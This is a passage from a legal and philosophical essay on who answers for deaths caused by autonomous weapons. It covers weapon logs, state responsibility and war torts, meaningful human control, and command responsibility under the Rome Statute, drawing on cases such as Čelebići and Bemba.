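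### What the machine recorded

Autonomous weapons could make some investigations easier because investigators would depend less on memory. After a night attack by infantry, investigators may have little besides the soldiers' memories, which are unreliable and sometimes self-serving. An autonomous weapon can record its position, what its sensors detected, how its software classified each detection and when it fired. The control station can record who launched the weapon and what limits they set.

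The records exist only if someone designs the system to keep them. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, a paper from INSS, the research institute of the US National Defense University, proposes a continuous archive of what the system did, the sequence of decisions and the operator's inputs. A loitering munition would have to transmit its data before it destroys itself, and enemy jamming may prevent this. The army also controls the archive and can keep it secret from the victims and from foreign courts.

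Even a complete log might not explain the attack. Oxford Political Review's *Who Is to Blame for the Doings of the Death Machine?* (2026) notes that investigators can see the inputs and outputs of such a system but may not understand the process in between. A log could show that the software classified a bus as a rocket launcher, but not why.

The commander's guilt depends on what he knew when he launched the weapon, and investigators can establish that from ordinary documents such as test reports, warnings, intelligence on civilian traffic and the mission settings. The lack of an explanation for why the weapon acted as it did matters more for the engineers' case, because without one investigators may be unable to tell a careless design from an unavoidable error.

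### Fewer deaths to answer for

Defenders of existing law also argue that more precise weapons would reduce the number of unlawful deaths that anyone has to answer for. Schmitt suggests that an autonomous weapon might carry better sensors than a crewed aircraft, use non-lethal force that the aircraft cannot, or make better decisions than a person could in a very dangerous place. An army denied such a weapon could lawfully attack with a cruder one, so a ban might lead to more civilian deaths. Schmitt admitted in 2013 that nobody could yet say with authority that autonomous weapons would do less harm.

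Heller (2023) adds that human soldiers also make targeting mistakes, which are already hard to punish under the law. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), a reply to Heller, questions whether human and autonomous warfare can be cleanly compared. An autonomous weapon works within a network of people, software and crewed vehicles, so an accurate strike may depend as much on an analyst as on the weapon.

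If the claim about precision is true, it is a good reason not to ban the weapons, but it leaves open who answers for the deaths that still occur. Greater precision might also add to commanders' duties. Schmitt's rule about the least harmful weapon can require autonomous weapons as well as exclude them, so a commander who chose a cruder weapon over an available, more precise autonomous one could have to justify that choice.

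### How far the artillery comparison holds

This view depends entirely on the similarity between launching an autonomous weapon and firing a gun. The table compares four weapons on the points that matter for the launch decision.

| Weapon | Time from decision to impact | What determines the victim |
|---|---|---|
| Artillery shell | About a minute | The coordinates that the officer chose |
| Naval mine | Days to years | Whichever ship sets it off |
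| Harpy-type munition | Minutes to hours | A match with a library of radar signals |
| Drone with learned recognition | Minutes to hours | A neural network's classification of what the camera sees |

An artillery officer chooses the coordinates, knows roughly how far the shells will scatter and can have someone observe the area until the moment of firing. If the target is a bunker, it will still be there when the shells land. A commander who launches an autonomous munition that flies for two minutes to a fenced airfield and attacks only parked bombers is about as well informed as the artillery officer, so it seems fair to judge both in the same way.

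The comparison weakens as the flight gets longer. A bus travelling at 40 kilometres an hour covers about 700 metres during a one-minute flight, so an observer can see it approaching and tell the gunners to wait. During a two-hour flight it covers 80 kilometres, so no observer at the launch site could have known about it. Defenders can reasonably answer that the commander chose the two hours and must justify them, but he then answers for a prediction about traffic across a whole district rather than a judgement about a place he could observe.

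Lieber Institute's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* uses naval mines to show that autonomous weapons are much older than AI. States set rules for these mines rather than relying on the judgement of whoever laid them. The Hague Convention of 1907 on submarine mines prohibits unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control of them. Most states have since banned anti-personnel mines. This history supports judging people on the decision to deploy a weapon, but it also suggests that weapons that may act long after deployment need specific limits.

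A weapon that makes several attacks raises a related difficulty. Horowitz and Scharre cite Article 36, the British organisation that introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. It accepts that one attack can include several targets, but holds that human control stops being meaningful when a weapon makes multiple attacks that each need timely consideration of the target, the context and the likely effects. Horowitz and Scharre leave open whether people must control each attack or only the broader decision. They acknowledge that a faulty autonomous weapon could engage many wrong targets, whereas a misaimed shell does its damage in one place.

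The comparison with artillery is weakest for weapons that use learned recognition. Shells scatter around the aiming point in a pattern that gunners know from trials, regardless of who is there, whereas a neural network's errors often depend on who or what is in the area. Suppose a network misidentified 1 per cent of civilian vehicles in testing because it took every lorry carrying pipes for a rocket launcher and made no other errors. An officer who expects ten civilian vehicles in a valley would calculate an average of 0.1 errors. But if farmers there are laying irrigation pipes and five of the ten vehicles carry them, the officer should expect five errors.

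He could not have learned this from the overall error rate. Engineers made the mistake when they chose the training images, perhaps years earlier. Responsible Statecraft reports that the legal scholar Laurie Blank calls this problem "temporal accountability collapse", because by the time someone dies, the death is hard to trace to the original human mistake. Jenks and Roff (2022) argue in *AI Enabled Weapons* that these weapons will challenge commanders in ways that earlier "smart" weapons did not.

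Existing law offers a partial remedy. Schmitt notes that a state must review the legality of a new weapon before using it, and again after any significant modification, which would presumably include retraining the software. Good reviewers might ask for error rates by type of vehicle and require the army to pass them on to commanders. An officer who then ignored a warning about such errors would be as answerable as one who ignored a firing table. If nobody had looked for the errors, the officer would have a strong defence, and the people most at fault would be the engineers, testers and reviewers, whom the rules on launching an attack were not written to cover.

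## The view that responsibility must be reassigned or built in

A third group of writers accepts that current law leaves nobody responsible for some deaths, but thinks states can deal with this without banning every autonomous weapon. Some want the state to be responsible for what its weapons do, even if no officer or engineer was careless. Others want rules that keep people in control, so that somebody can always be held responsible. Still others would divide responsibility among everyone who designed, bought, commanded and operated the weapon.

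### How the law holds states responsible

The International Law Commission, a UN body that drafts and codifies international law, completed its articles on state responsibility in 2001. The articles are not a treaty, but international courts treat many of them as customary law. A state commits a wrongful act when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. Under Article 4, the conduct of a state's organs, including its army, counts as the state's own. Under Article 31, the state must make full reparation for the injury caused by its wrongful act.

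Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, applies the same idea to war. A party that violates the Conventions or the Protocol must pay compensation "if the case demands", and it is responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces. The United States has not ratified the Protocol but supports many of its rules.

Suppose an army's autonomous drone destroys a bus. The victims' government must first show that an army unit launched the drone, which makes the attack the attacking state's own act. Crootof points out that this holds whether we compare the drone to an ordinary weapon or to a soldier. The government must then show that the attack broke a rule, perhaps because the unit never checked whether buses used the road. If it succeeds, the attacking state owes restitution (restoring what existed before), compensation for what it cannot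 restore, and satisfaction, such as an acknowledgement of the breach or a formal apology. Since restitution cannot bring back the passengers, in practice the state owes money and an apology.

Attribution is harder if a state gives such drones to a militia. The relevant rule is then Article 8, which covers private groups acting under a state's direction or control. In its 1986 judgment on American support for Nicaraguan rebels, the International Court of Justice held that even financing and equipping a force, selecting its targets and planning its operations was not enough to attribute the force's acts to the state. Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, a paper on cyber weapons, warn lawyers not to apply this test to a state's own armed forces, where Article 4 is enough.

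The breach is usually the hardest thing to prove, because the rules on attack mostly require what is feasible and reasonable. If the unit took every feasible precaution and an unforeseeable fault caused the drone to hit the bus, the state can plausibly argue that it broke no rule and owes nothing.

### War torts

Crootof proposes a new category, the "war tort". In domestic law, a tort is a civil wrong for which the victim can claim compensation, such as a careless driver's collision with a cyclist. She defines a war tort as a serious violation of the law of war that gives rise to state responsibility. The same act may also be a war crime. She argues for strict liability, so the state would have to pay for the bus even if everyone had been careful.

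Crootof compares autonomous weapons to the machines of the Industrial Revolution, which accidentally injured many strangers. Courts responded by developing modern accident law, which makes dangerous but useful activities more expensive instead of forbidding them. She thinks autonomous weapons are too useful to prohibit, so the law should make states pay for the harm these weapons cause. States decide which weapons to buy and how to use them, and they can afford the compensation.

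An alternative is to make careless deployment a war crime. Azerbaijan and the Netherlands already allow prosecutions for war crimes committed through negligence. Crootof rejects this because fatal accidents are so common in war that almost every commander would be a criminal, and prosecutors would seem to choose their cases for political reasons. She also doubts that such a crime could stay limited to autonomous weapons, since it is hard to justify punishing a careless drone launch but not careless shelling with the same result. These are good objections to a general crime of negligence, but they seem weaker against a narrow one, such as launching a weapon outside the conditions for which the army has certified it.

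The downing of Iran Air Flight 655 gives some idea of how states respond to such a claim. In July 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes*, using the new Aegis combat system, mistook the airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. The crew authorised the shot, so Aegis was not acting as an autonomous weapon. Iran sued at the International Court of Justice, and the United States disputed the court's jurisdiction. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families, but it never admitted fault, and the Navy never publicly punished anyone.

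Crootof suggests that states object more to being blamed than to paying. The United States offered compensation soon after the attack but would not accept that it had committed a "criminal act". She thinks states might acknowledge their mistakes more readily if the law distinguished war torts from war crimes. That may be true, but a state that can already settle without admitting anything has little reason to accept automatic liability.

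The families could not have brought the case themselves, because the International Court of Justice hears only disputes between states, and only with their consent. People whose own government is allied with the attacker, or doesn't care about them, may have nobody to bring a claim for them. National courts generally cannot judge another state's military acts either. In 2012 the International Court of Justice ruled that Italy had violated Germany's immunity by letting Italian courts hear claims over Nazi war crimes, so a claim over a faulty drone would be very unlikely to succeed. War torts would therefore need their own claims body. The UN Security Council created a claims body for losses from Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, and it paid out about $52 billion, but Iraq had lost the war and could not refuse. Crootof herself observes that states have shown little interest in effective international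 tort law.

### What compensation leaves out

A state may compensate victims in full without settling which individuals are to blame. *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (Amoroso and Tamburrini, 2021) argues that strict liability for states cannot make up for a decline in criminal responsibility, because compensation repairs harm but does not condemn the act as a conviction does. According to Human Rights Watch (2015), the law of war requires personal accountability for grave breaches, the most serious war crimes.

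Crootof has a good answer to this. Grave breaches are wilful by definition, so if nobody acted intentionally or recklessly, there is no crime to prosecute. Where someone did, she wants criminal trials to continue. The problem is more likely to be practical, because a government that has paid the families may lose interest in finding out whether an officer was reckless.

Secrecy makes this worse. Malik and colleagues note that a state could establish internally who authorised an autonomous operation and still tell its parliament nothing. They propose that governments notify a legislative oversight committee within 72 hours of authorising certain offensive cyber systems. Of the six committees they examined, at most one could lawfully receive such a notice today, partly because the laws that give these committees access to secrets often exclude current operations.

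The source of the compensation also matters. If the treasury pays, the officers who chose the weapon lose nothing, so the payment may not make them more careful. A government could charge it to the defence ministry's budget instead.

### Tracking and tracing

Compensation comes after someone has died, but advocates of meaningful human control, such as Article 36, want the law to ensure beforehand that a person can prevent the death or answer for it. Amoroso and Tamburrini give three reasons why governments took up the idea: people without technical knowledge can understand it, states that disagree can all use it, and it doesn't require a definition of autonomy. But because the phrase is broad enough for all these states to accept, it gives an army little guidance.

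The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a more exact account in 2018. They started from a theory of free will on which people control what they do if their behaviour responds to reasons and they take responsibility for it. Applied to machines, this gives two conditions:

- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts on which those reasons depend.
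- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in its design or use understands what the system can do and what effects it may have, and recognises that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects.

A person can meet these conditions without approving each shot, and merely pressing the button, as in Horowitz and Scharre's example, is not enough.

Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down incoming rockets, meets the tracking and tracing conditions in its usual role. Its operators want to stop rockets that would hit people and leave other objects alone. The radar measures a rocket's path, the computer predicts where it will land, and the system can ignore rockets heading for empty ground. The system satisfies tracking because it measures most of the facts that matter to its operators. It also satisfies tracing, since the trained crew know what it does and are answerable for switching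 it on. The result could be different in airspace full of friendly aircraft, as the Patriot shootdowns in Iraq suggest.

The Harpy NG, a newer version of the Harpy, can search for radars for up to nine hours. Suppose an officer launches one over a district with several towns, wanting to destroy enemy radars but not one parked beside a school. Amoroso and Tamburrini warn that the enemy may move a radar from an uninhabited place to one near a school or hospital while the weapon is in the air. The weapon fails the tracking condition because the radar's signal stays the same and it attacks even though the officer now has a strong reason to hold fire.

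The launch may still satisfy tracing, because the officer knew that the weapon cannot detect schools. He is then clearly answerable for launching a weapon that he could not control in this sense. The two conditions are better suited to judging particular uses than whole types of weapon, since a ten-minute flight over open sea might meet both.

The tracing condition is harder to satisfy when a neural network identifies the targets. In the earlier example of the farmers' pipes, the engineers may understand the network and the officer the valley, but no one understands both. Telling officers the network's error rate for each type of vehicle would help here too.

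The philosopher Seumas Miller (2025) doubts that a machine can respond to moral reasons at all. A programmer can only give it physical substitutes for moral properties, such as an instruction to shoot armed figures in light blue uniforms who are not close to other people. He thinks such substitutes are unlikely to match the moral properties reliably. This seems too pessimistic for rockets, because a rocket's path reveals most of what matters. It is more convincing for people, because a man holding a rifle may be about to shoot or to surrender.

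Crootof raises a different problem, which is that a well-tested weapon might kill civilians even when a well-trained operator made an informed decision to use it. We would know that the operator was in control, but a court could not convict him without the mental element of a crime. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions would therefore not close the accountability gap in criminal law, although this does not refute their theory, which concerns moral responsibility.

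### A graded model

Amoroso and Tamburrini want legal rules on control that make criminal responsibility possible. They give the human three tasks: to prevent the weapon's mistakes, to be someone a court can hold responsible, and to ensure that a moral agent makes decisions about people's lives. They think no single rule can achieve this for every weapon, so they adapt a five-level scale from the roboticist Noel Sharkey.

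| Level | Who selects and attacks | When Amoroso and Tamburrini would allow it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | By default |
| 2 | Software suggests targets and a person chooses among them | By default |
| 3 | Software selects a target and a person must approve it | If states agree, for targets that people chose during planning, or for human targets where no civilians are present |
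| 4 | The weapon selects and attacks while a person can stop it | If states agree, only for defence against objects such as incoming missiles |
| 5 | The weapon selects and attacks with no further human involvement | Not at all, unless limits on place and time are so tight that the targeting decision is really a person's |

States would write the exceptions as if-then rules. For instance, if a weapon defends only against objects and operates in a sufficiently predictable setting, a supervisor with a veto is enough. A weapon that loiters, learns or works in a swarm would generally need more human control.

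British experience with the Brimstone missile gives their caution some support. In one mode, the missile searches for targets inside an area the operator has marked out. The rules of engagement in Afghanistan did not permit this, so the Royal Air Force had the missile modified to let a person select the target with a laser.

Levels 1 to 3 keep a human in the loop, so weapons at those levels are not autonomous by the definition used so far. Amoroso and Tamburrini's model therefore bans autonomous weapons unless states expressly agree on an exception, which puts it much closer to the campaigners' position than its flexible design suggests. It is also stricter than the ICRC's 2021 proposal, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest. Amoroso and Tamburrini prefer international agreement to letting each government decide, because a government can change its own rules.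 Senior American officials, for example, can waive parts of the Pentagon's policy.

The default could also encourage armies to add an approval button to a weapon that works well without one. Amoroso and Tamburrini try to prevent this by requiring systems to give operators understandable information and the reasons for each proposed target. Without this information, the person at level 3 would be easy to prosecute for mistakes but would prevent few of them.

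### From control to command

*Meaningful Human Command* (2026) rejects this emphasis on control. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues argue that it makes little sense to buy autonomous machines and then supervise them so closely that they lose their speed, or stop working when the enemy jams the radio link. The UN's expert group has also moved from the phrase "meaningful human control" towards one about human judgement and control suited to the context.

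Their model is mission command, which many Western armies already use with human subordinates. The commander sets the purpose, the limits and the acceptable risk, and the subordinate decides how to carry out the task. An earlier proposal under the same name, by Devitt in 2023, worked more like the advance directives patients use to record their wishes about medical care. People would specify beforehand what a machine may do in a range of situations.

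In the detailed example in Hepworth and colleagues' paper, an unarmed robotic vehicle carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander tells it to put concealment before speed and to notify her with a recommendation if a change of route would add more than 5 per cent to the journey. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7 per cent. The vehicle's message does not get through, so it takes the detour, and the commander approves when she later receives the message.

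That is sensible for an ambulance. If the machine were a munition and the limit protected a village, relaxing it would remove the precaution that made the attack lawful, and the commander's approval might come after the villagers were dead. An army that applied this idea to weapons would need some limits that the machine could never relax.

Mission command also depends on being able to punish subordinates who exceed their orders. A lieutenant can lose his post or go to prison, but a machine cannot be punished in any comparable way. Hepworth and colleagues accept that mutual trust does not carry over to machines, and rely instead on testing, training and accountability at the level of the whole unit. They also say that a chain of human decisions always precedes deployment, but this leaves open Sparrow's question of whether anyone in the chain deserves the blame.

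### Sharing responsibility within the armed forces

Matthew Miller, a US Army lawyer, also relies on command in *Command Responsibility* (2021) but sets firmer conditions. He defines meaningful human control as whatever control a commander needs to command responsibly. The commander must be able to understand what the weapon can and cannot do, limit at least where and when it operates, and investigate when it does something unexpected.

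He imagines an autonomous anti-tank weapon that mistakes civilian vehicles for tanks slightly more often than people do. A commander could confine it to stretches of road far from towns when traffic is light, and use roadblocks to keep civilians out. Closer to a town, she could add no-fire areas around hospitals. Among dense civilian traffic, she might need a person to approve or supervise each attack. She would also decide beforehand whether the weapon should continue or stop if it loses contact, a kind of fixed limit the ambulance lacked.

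Responsibility then extends up the chain of command. If the commander relied on a wrong assessment of the weapon's reliability, a superior may face discipline for training her badly. The commander may be liable herself if she should have known better. Matthew Miller accepts that nobody would be liable for an unforeseeable failure, but says this can happen only once, because the army must then investigate and prevent a repetition.

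One failure can still sink a cruise ship. It is also unclear what counts as a repeated failure when the software has learned to recognise its targets. If it mistakes irrigation pipes for a rocket launcher in March and mistakes a crane for one in May, the army could call the second mistake new. Matthew Miller partly anticipates this problem. He thinks that if investigators cannot find out why the weapon failed, commanders will probably have to restrict it severely or stop using it. His position comes close to a ban on weapons whose behaviour nobody can explain.

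Seumas Miller has a theory of how several people can share responsibility for one death. A soldier sees a man who seems to be burying a bomb. A drone crew confirms this from close-up video, the commander gives the order, and the operator fires. Each person intends that the man be killed only if he is planting a bomb, and each relies on the others. On Miller's theory, they are all individually responsible for their own part and jointly responsible for the death.

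He adds that institutions can create responsibilities by designing roles. An army might require a named official to certify how often a weapon misidentifies each type of vehicle. An official who signed without checking would have failed in a specific duty, even if nobody had held that duty before. Dickinson (2018) similarly argues in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* that the debate has overlooked administrative accountability, which can include internal inquiries and discipline.

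Seumas Miller would still prohibit weapons that nobody can override. He would allow a human on the loop only where a human in the loop could not do the job, for example against a very large number of attackers at once.

### Manufacturers and the problem of many hands

The engineers who chose the training images may work for a private company and not be subject to military discipline. Seumas Miller argues that designers and manufacturers share the moral responsibility if they knew that a weapon was dangerously unpredictable. A legal version of this view would extend product liability to autonomous weapons. Under product liability, the maker of a defective product pays for the injuries it causes, often without proof of carelessness. The manufacturer usually knows most about the software and may be able to fix it most cheaply.

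But a defect in a weapon is hard to define. Suppose the contract requires the software to identify vehicles correctly 99 per cent of the time. It does so, and the bus it misidentified is among the remaining 1 per cent. The company delivered what the army ordered, and government officials chose the 99 per cent standard. The legal scholar Geoffrey Corn would therefore hold the officials who procure a weapon responsible for failures that its review should have foreseen. Crootof objects that this is effectively criminal negligence and has the same problems. The proposal seems more reasonable as a basis for dismissing officials than for imprisoning them.

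Manufacturer liability might work best if the state compensated the victim's family first and then recovered the money from the company when the weapon did not meet the terms of its contract. The family would not have to prove anything about the software, while the state would have the test results and the lawyers to pursue the claim. A company that expected such claims would probably raise its prices, but a safer competitor could then charge less.

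When many people share responsibility, it can easily happen that none of them is held responsible. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands. Amoroso and Tamburrini describe how each person might defend himself. The commander could blame a bizarre software error, the programmer could say he had only a limited role, and the reviewer could say he was unable to test the weapon in every possible battle, and all three may be telling the truth.

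Seumas Miller replies that joint responsibility does not shrink as more people share it. This is convincing for the drone crew, whose members pursue one aim and know what the others are doing. But an engineer who labelled images five years earlier had no part in a shared plan to attack that vehicle. For people like her, assigning specific duties to named people is more useful than a theory of joint action.

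He also suggests that courts could hold a whole unit criminally liable, with heavier penalties for commanders than for subordinates. This could help where many people each made a mistake too small to prosecute. But he would define the unit by the members culpable for the outcome, so if everyone did their job properly, the court would have nobody to punish.

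## Whether command responsibility covers harm done by a machine

In criminal law, command responsibility applies to people who fail to control other people. It is narrower than Matthew Miller's proposal that commanders answer for the weapons they deploy, which is also the answer armed forces often give when asked who would be to blame. The International Criminal Court (ICC) requires proof of effective control, a subordinate's crime, actual or presumed knowledge, and a failure to prevent or punish. It also requires proof that the crime resulted from the superior's failure to exercise proper control.

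Legal scholars disagree about whether an autonomous weapon can take the subordinate's place in the doctrine of command responsibility. Buchan and Tsagourias (2020) argue in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility* that it can, at least for software that attacks computer networks, while Spadaro (2023) argues in *A Weapon is No Subordinate* that it cannot.

### From Yamashita to the Rome Statute

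The modern doctrine goes back to the trial of General Tomoyuki Yamashita, who commanded the Japanese army in the Philippines when Japanese troops killed thousands of civilians there in 1944 and 1945. An American military commission sentenced him to death without proof that he had ordered the killings. He claimed that the American advance had cut him off from his troops. The US Supreme Court declined to intervene, and the army hanged him in February 1946. An officer who lost radio contact with an autonomous weapon might offer a similar defence, a kind that later courts have taken more seriously.

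The doctrine became part of treaty law in 1977 with Additional Protocol I. Under Article 86, a subordinate's breach does not absolve superiors who failed to take all feasible measures to prevent or repress it, if they knew or "had information which should have enabled them to conclude" that it was happening or about to happen. Article 87, as the ICRC summarises it, requires commanders to prevent, suppress and report grave breaches by their subordinates. The UN tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda later applied similar rules to individual defendants. The ICC applies Article 28 of the *Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court*.

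### Whether a weapon can be a subordinate

Courts judge effective control by what a superior could actually do. In the *Čelebići* case, named after a Bosnian prison camp where guards killed and tortured detainees, the Yugoslavia tribunal convicted Zdravko Mucić because he ran the camp in practice. It acquitted Zejnil Delalić, who coordinated forces in the area but had no command over the guards.

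The ICC's trial judges listed ten signs of effective control in the case of Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician whose troops committed crimes in the Central African Republic. The signs include the power to issue orders and ensure that people follow them, to discipline and promote, and to send forces into battle and withdraw them. Buchan and Tsagourias think that most of these signs apply to autonomous weapons. A commander can restrict a weapon to certain targets and a certain period, monitor its reports, change its instructions, and replace or withdraw it. Like a soldier, the weapon makes its own choices within limits that the command system sets.

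Spadaro replies that commanders can direct, limit and withdraw every weapon they have, but nobody treats a howitzer as a subordinate. Some of the signs, such as promotion, discipline and a shared ideology, make sense only for people. Article 28 refers to "forces", which legal commentators take to mean organised armed forces and units. Spadaro also points out that effective control includes the ability to punish offenders or refer them for prosecution. Nobody can do either to a drone, so she concludes that nobody has effective control over one.

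Buchan and Tsagourias anticipate part of this objection. The trial judges in *Bemba* defined "repress" broadly enough to include restraining or holding back. A commander can do this to a weapon by correcting its software or taking it out of service. A commander cannot have a weapon prosecuted, but the law does not require commanders to do what is impossible.

More seriously, their approach covers too few weapons. They accept that effective control becomes doubtful when a weapon acts too fast for anyone to supervise or works where nobody can reach it. Their example is Stuxnet, the software that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges from inside a network with no internet connection. They say effective control is absent if a weapon pursues a goal outside its commander's instructions. So their approach works best for closely supervised weapons, whose commanders are the easiest to prosecute for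 their own decisions anyway.

They also ask whether programmers could be superiors. A programmer within the chain of command normally supports the commander's control rather than replacing it. A programmer outside the chain might share control in very exceptional circumstances, if he decides how the weapon will behave and the commander relies on his decisions without question. They do not count manufacturers, developers or the officials who approve a weapon for use as superiors.

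### Whether a machine can commit a crime

A superior is liable only if a subordinate committed a crime or was about to. In Spadaro's view, the crime must have all its elements, including the mental element. The Rome Statute defines the crime of attacking civilians as "intentionally directing attacks" against them, and a machine has no intentions of the kind that criminal law recognises.

One of Buchan and Tsagourias's two answers is that a weapon can satisfy the mental element, because its sensors make it "aware" of circumstances and its code can make it virtually certain that an attack will destroy the target. Spadaro objects that the mental element concerns blameworthiness, which only people can have.

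They prefer their other answer, that the machine only has to carry out the forbidden act. If a soldier with a severe mental illness kills civilians, he may not be guilty, but his commander can still be liable for failing to stop him. Commanders must also intervene before a crime is complete, when nobody can yet establish what the offender intends. Spadaro responds that such excuses are exceptional for people, whereas a machine never has the mental element.

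An honest mistake seems a better comparison than mental illness. A soldier who makes one generally commits no war crime, because under Article 32 of the Rome Statute a mistake of fact excludes criminal responsibility if it negates the mental element. His commander then has no crime to prevent or punish. If the forbidden act alone were enough for command responsibility, the commander could be liable for failing to prevent an honest mistake. Buchan and Tsagourias could avoid this by applying their rule only to machines. That would be a new rule, though there may be good reasons for it, and it would expose a commander to prosecution for a drone's mistake but not for a soldier's identical one.

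The two sides also disagree about what command responsibility punishes. In *Halilović* (2005), the Yugoslavia tribunal held that a commander answers for neglecting his own duty, in proportion to the gravity of his subordinates' crimes. Article 28 makes him responsible "for crimes" that his forces committed. Buchan and Tsagourias prefer the tribunal's view because a commander can neglect his duty whether or not anybody else is guilty. But the tribunal also assumed that subordinates had committed crimes, so the case only weakly supports holding a commander responsible when no subordinate is guilty.

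The Rome Statute requires judges to interpret the definitions of crimes strictly, without extending them by analogy, and to resolve ambiguities in favour of the accused. Article 28 does not itself define a crime, but judges used to this rule would probably hesitate to count drones among a commander's "forces".

States could change this by making machines legal persons, as many have done with companies. American courts can convict a company of a crime and fine it, which also hurts its managers and owners. German law does not allow such convictions, because it requires an offender who could have chosen to do right. Spadaro, like Sparrow, doubts that anyone can punish a machine.

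### What the commander should have known

A commander who did not know about a crime can still be liable, but the legal texts set different standards.

| Source | What is enough without actual knowledge |
|---|---|
| Additional Protocol I, Article 86 | Having information that should have led the superior to conclude that a breach was happening or coming |
| Yugoslavia and Rwanda tribunals | Having "reason to know" |
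| Rome Statute, military commanders | Circumstances in which the commander "should have known" |
| Rome Statute, civilian superiors | Consciously disregarding information that clearly indicated the crimes |

According to the ICRC's *Command responsibility and failure to act*, the legal tests of what military commanders knew all rest on essentially the same idea, constructive knowledge, which treats people as knowing what they had the means to know. But courts have disagreed about whether commanders must look for information. The appeal judges in *Čelebići* held in 2001 that "reason to know" requires information already available to the superior that puts him on notice, such as reports that soldiers are violent or have been drinking before a mission. Amnesty International likewise argued in a brief to the ICC that customary law imposes no active duty to seek information.

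In 2009, the ICC judges who confirmed the charges against Bemba read "should have known" more strictly. They thought commanders had to find out what their troops were doing and could be negligent if they did not. The judges at Bemba's trial did not address this question.

If engineers wrote a report on a drone's errors but never sent it to the commander, she could say under the *Čelebići* standard that no information available to her warned of the problem. Under the stricter ICC standard, a prosecutor could argue that she should have asked for test results before using a new weapon. If she had received the report but not read it, her defence would be weak under either standard.

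In Buchan and Tsagourias's view, commanders cannot plead ignorance of the technology, and must examine the information a weapon gives them rather than simply trust it. Failures in an exercise, press reports of a defect or a neglected software update could all show that a commander should have known. They add that a reasonable commander would not deploy a weapon that she has not tested or whose behaviour she cannot reliably predict.

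But these standards concern knowledge of *crimes*. Reports that a soldier is violent suggest that he may commit a crime, while a test report on a drone suggests only that the drone will make mistakes. Unless those mistakes count as crimes, the commander may know all of the drone's faults and still not meet the knowledge requirement.

### What the commander has to do

The trial judges in *Čelebići* said that international law cannot require the impossible, so a superior has to take only the measures within his "material possibility". The Case Matrix Network reproduces the passage in its collected material on international criminal law.

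The *Bemba* appeal shows how much this can matter. In 2016, the trial judges convicted Bemba of murder, rape and pillage by his troops and sentenced him to 18 years in prison. In June 2018, the appeal judges reversed the conviction three to two. According to the ICC's *Summary of the Appeal Judgment* (2018), the majority found that the trial judges had underestimated the difficulties of "a remote commander sending troops to a foreign country". It also found that they had blamed Bemba for the poor results of inquiries merely because he had started them, and had judged his efforts against a whole wave of alleged crimes when the conviction could properly cover only one murder, the rape of 20 people and five acts of pillage.

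The two dissenting judges thought the majority had accepted Bemba's excuses uncritically. He had not pointed to any investigation that he had attempted and found impossible.

According to the full judgment, ICC (2018), the trial judges thought Bemba could have trained and supervised his troops, given them clearer orders, kept them away from civilians, and removed officers who committed or condoned crimes. Most of these measures have a close equivalent for an autonomous weapon. A commander can train operators to recognise the weapon's failures, restrict where and when it flies, and ground it until engineers have corrected a fault. Buchan and Tsagourias suggest that the commander might even have to warn the enemy if a weapon is loose in the enemy's network and nobody can recall it.

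Bemba's acquittal would help a commander who tried to fix a problem. If she reported a fault and the engineers sent an update that failed, she could argue that others had carried out a reasonable measure badly. A prosecutor would also have to specify in advance what she should have done. The appeal judges refused to consider whether Bemba should have moved his troops away from civilians, because no charging document had listed this measure.

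### Whether the failure has to cause the crime

Article 28 covers crimes that troops commit "as a result of" the commander's failure to exercise proper control. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia required no such link, and the judges in *Bemba* disagreed about what the phrase means. The trial chamber accepted that the link exists if the crimes would not have happened without the failure, but did not make this the only test. Judge Sylvia Steiner and the two dissenting appeal judges relied on a high probability that proper control would have prevented the crimes. Two of the judges who voted to acquit thought no causal link was necessary.

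A failure to punish a crime cannot have caused it. But when a commander fails to prevent one, causation might be easier to prove with a machine than with a soldier. Judges can only estimate whether more training would have stopped a soldier from pillaging a house. If a drone's sensor data survived, engineers could run it through the corrected software and see whether the software still chose the same target.

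### Crimes by the people around the weapon

A weapon's operator can be a subordinate even if the weapon itself cannot. If an operator deliberately sends a drone to attack a market, his commander may be liable for failing to prevent or punish the attack. Spadaro says superiors may be liable for programmers' crimes in the same way, but a prosecutor would first have to prove the programmer's crime, including its connection with the armed conflict and a causal link between the programming and the attack.

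If the operator reasonably trusted the weapon, he committed no crime and his commander is not liable as his superior. Strangely, the ICC may therefore convict a commander who carelessly failed to notice that her operator was planning a massacre, but not one who carelessly launched the weapon herself.

The commander can also be directly liable for an attack she launches or orders. The Rome Statute criminalizes intentional attacks on civilians and civilian objects. In wars between states, it also criminalizes attacks launched "in the knowledge" that the incidental civilian harm will be clearly excessive. The Statute has no separate crime of indiscriminate attack, so a prosecutor would have to argue that using a weapon that cannot tell civilians from fighters amounts to attacking civilians.

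### Intent and recklessness

Article 30 of the Rome Statute requires intent and knowledge unless another rule provides otherwise. A person intends a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". In *Katanga* (2014), the ICC's judges held that such awareness requires virtual certainty, meaning that the accused could hardly imagine the consequence not occurring.

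That seems to exclude recklessness, or consciously taking an unjustified risk. It also seems to exclude *dolus eventualis*, a related idea in continental European law, in which a person foresees a possible result and accepts it. The trial judges in *Lubanga* (2012) concluded that the Rome Statute had left out *dolus eventualis*.

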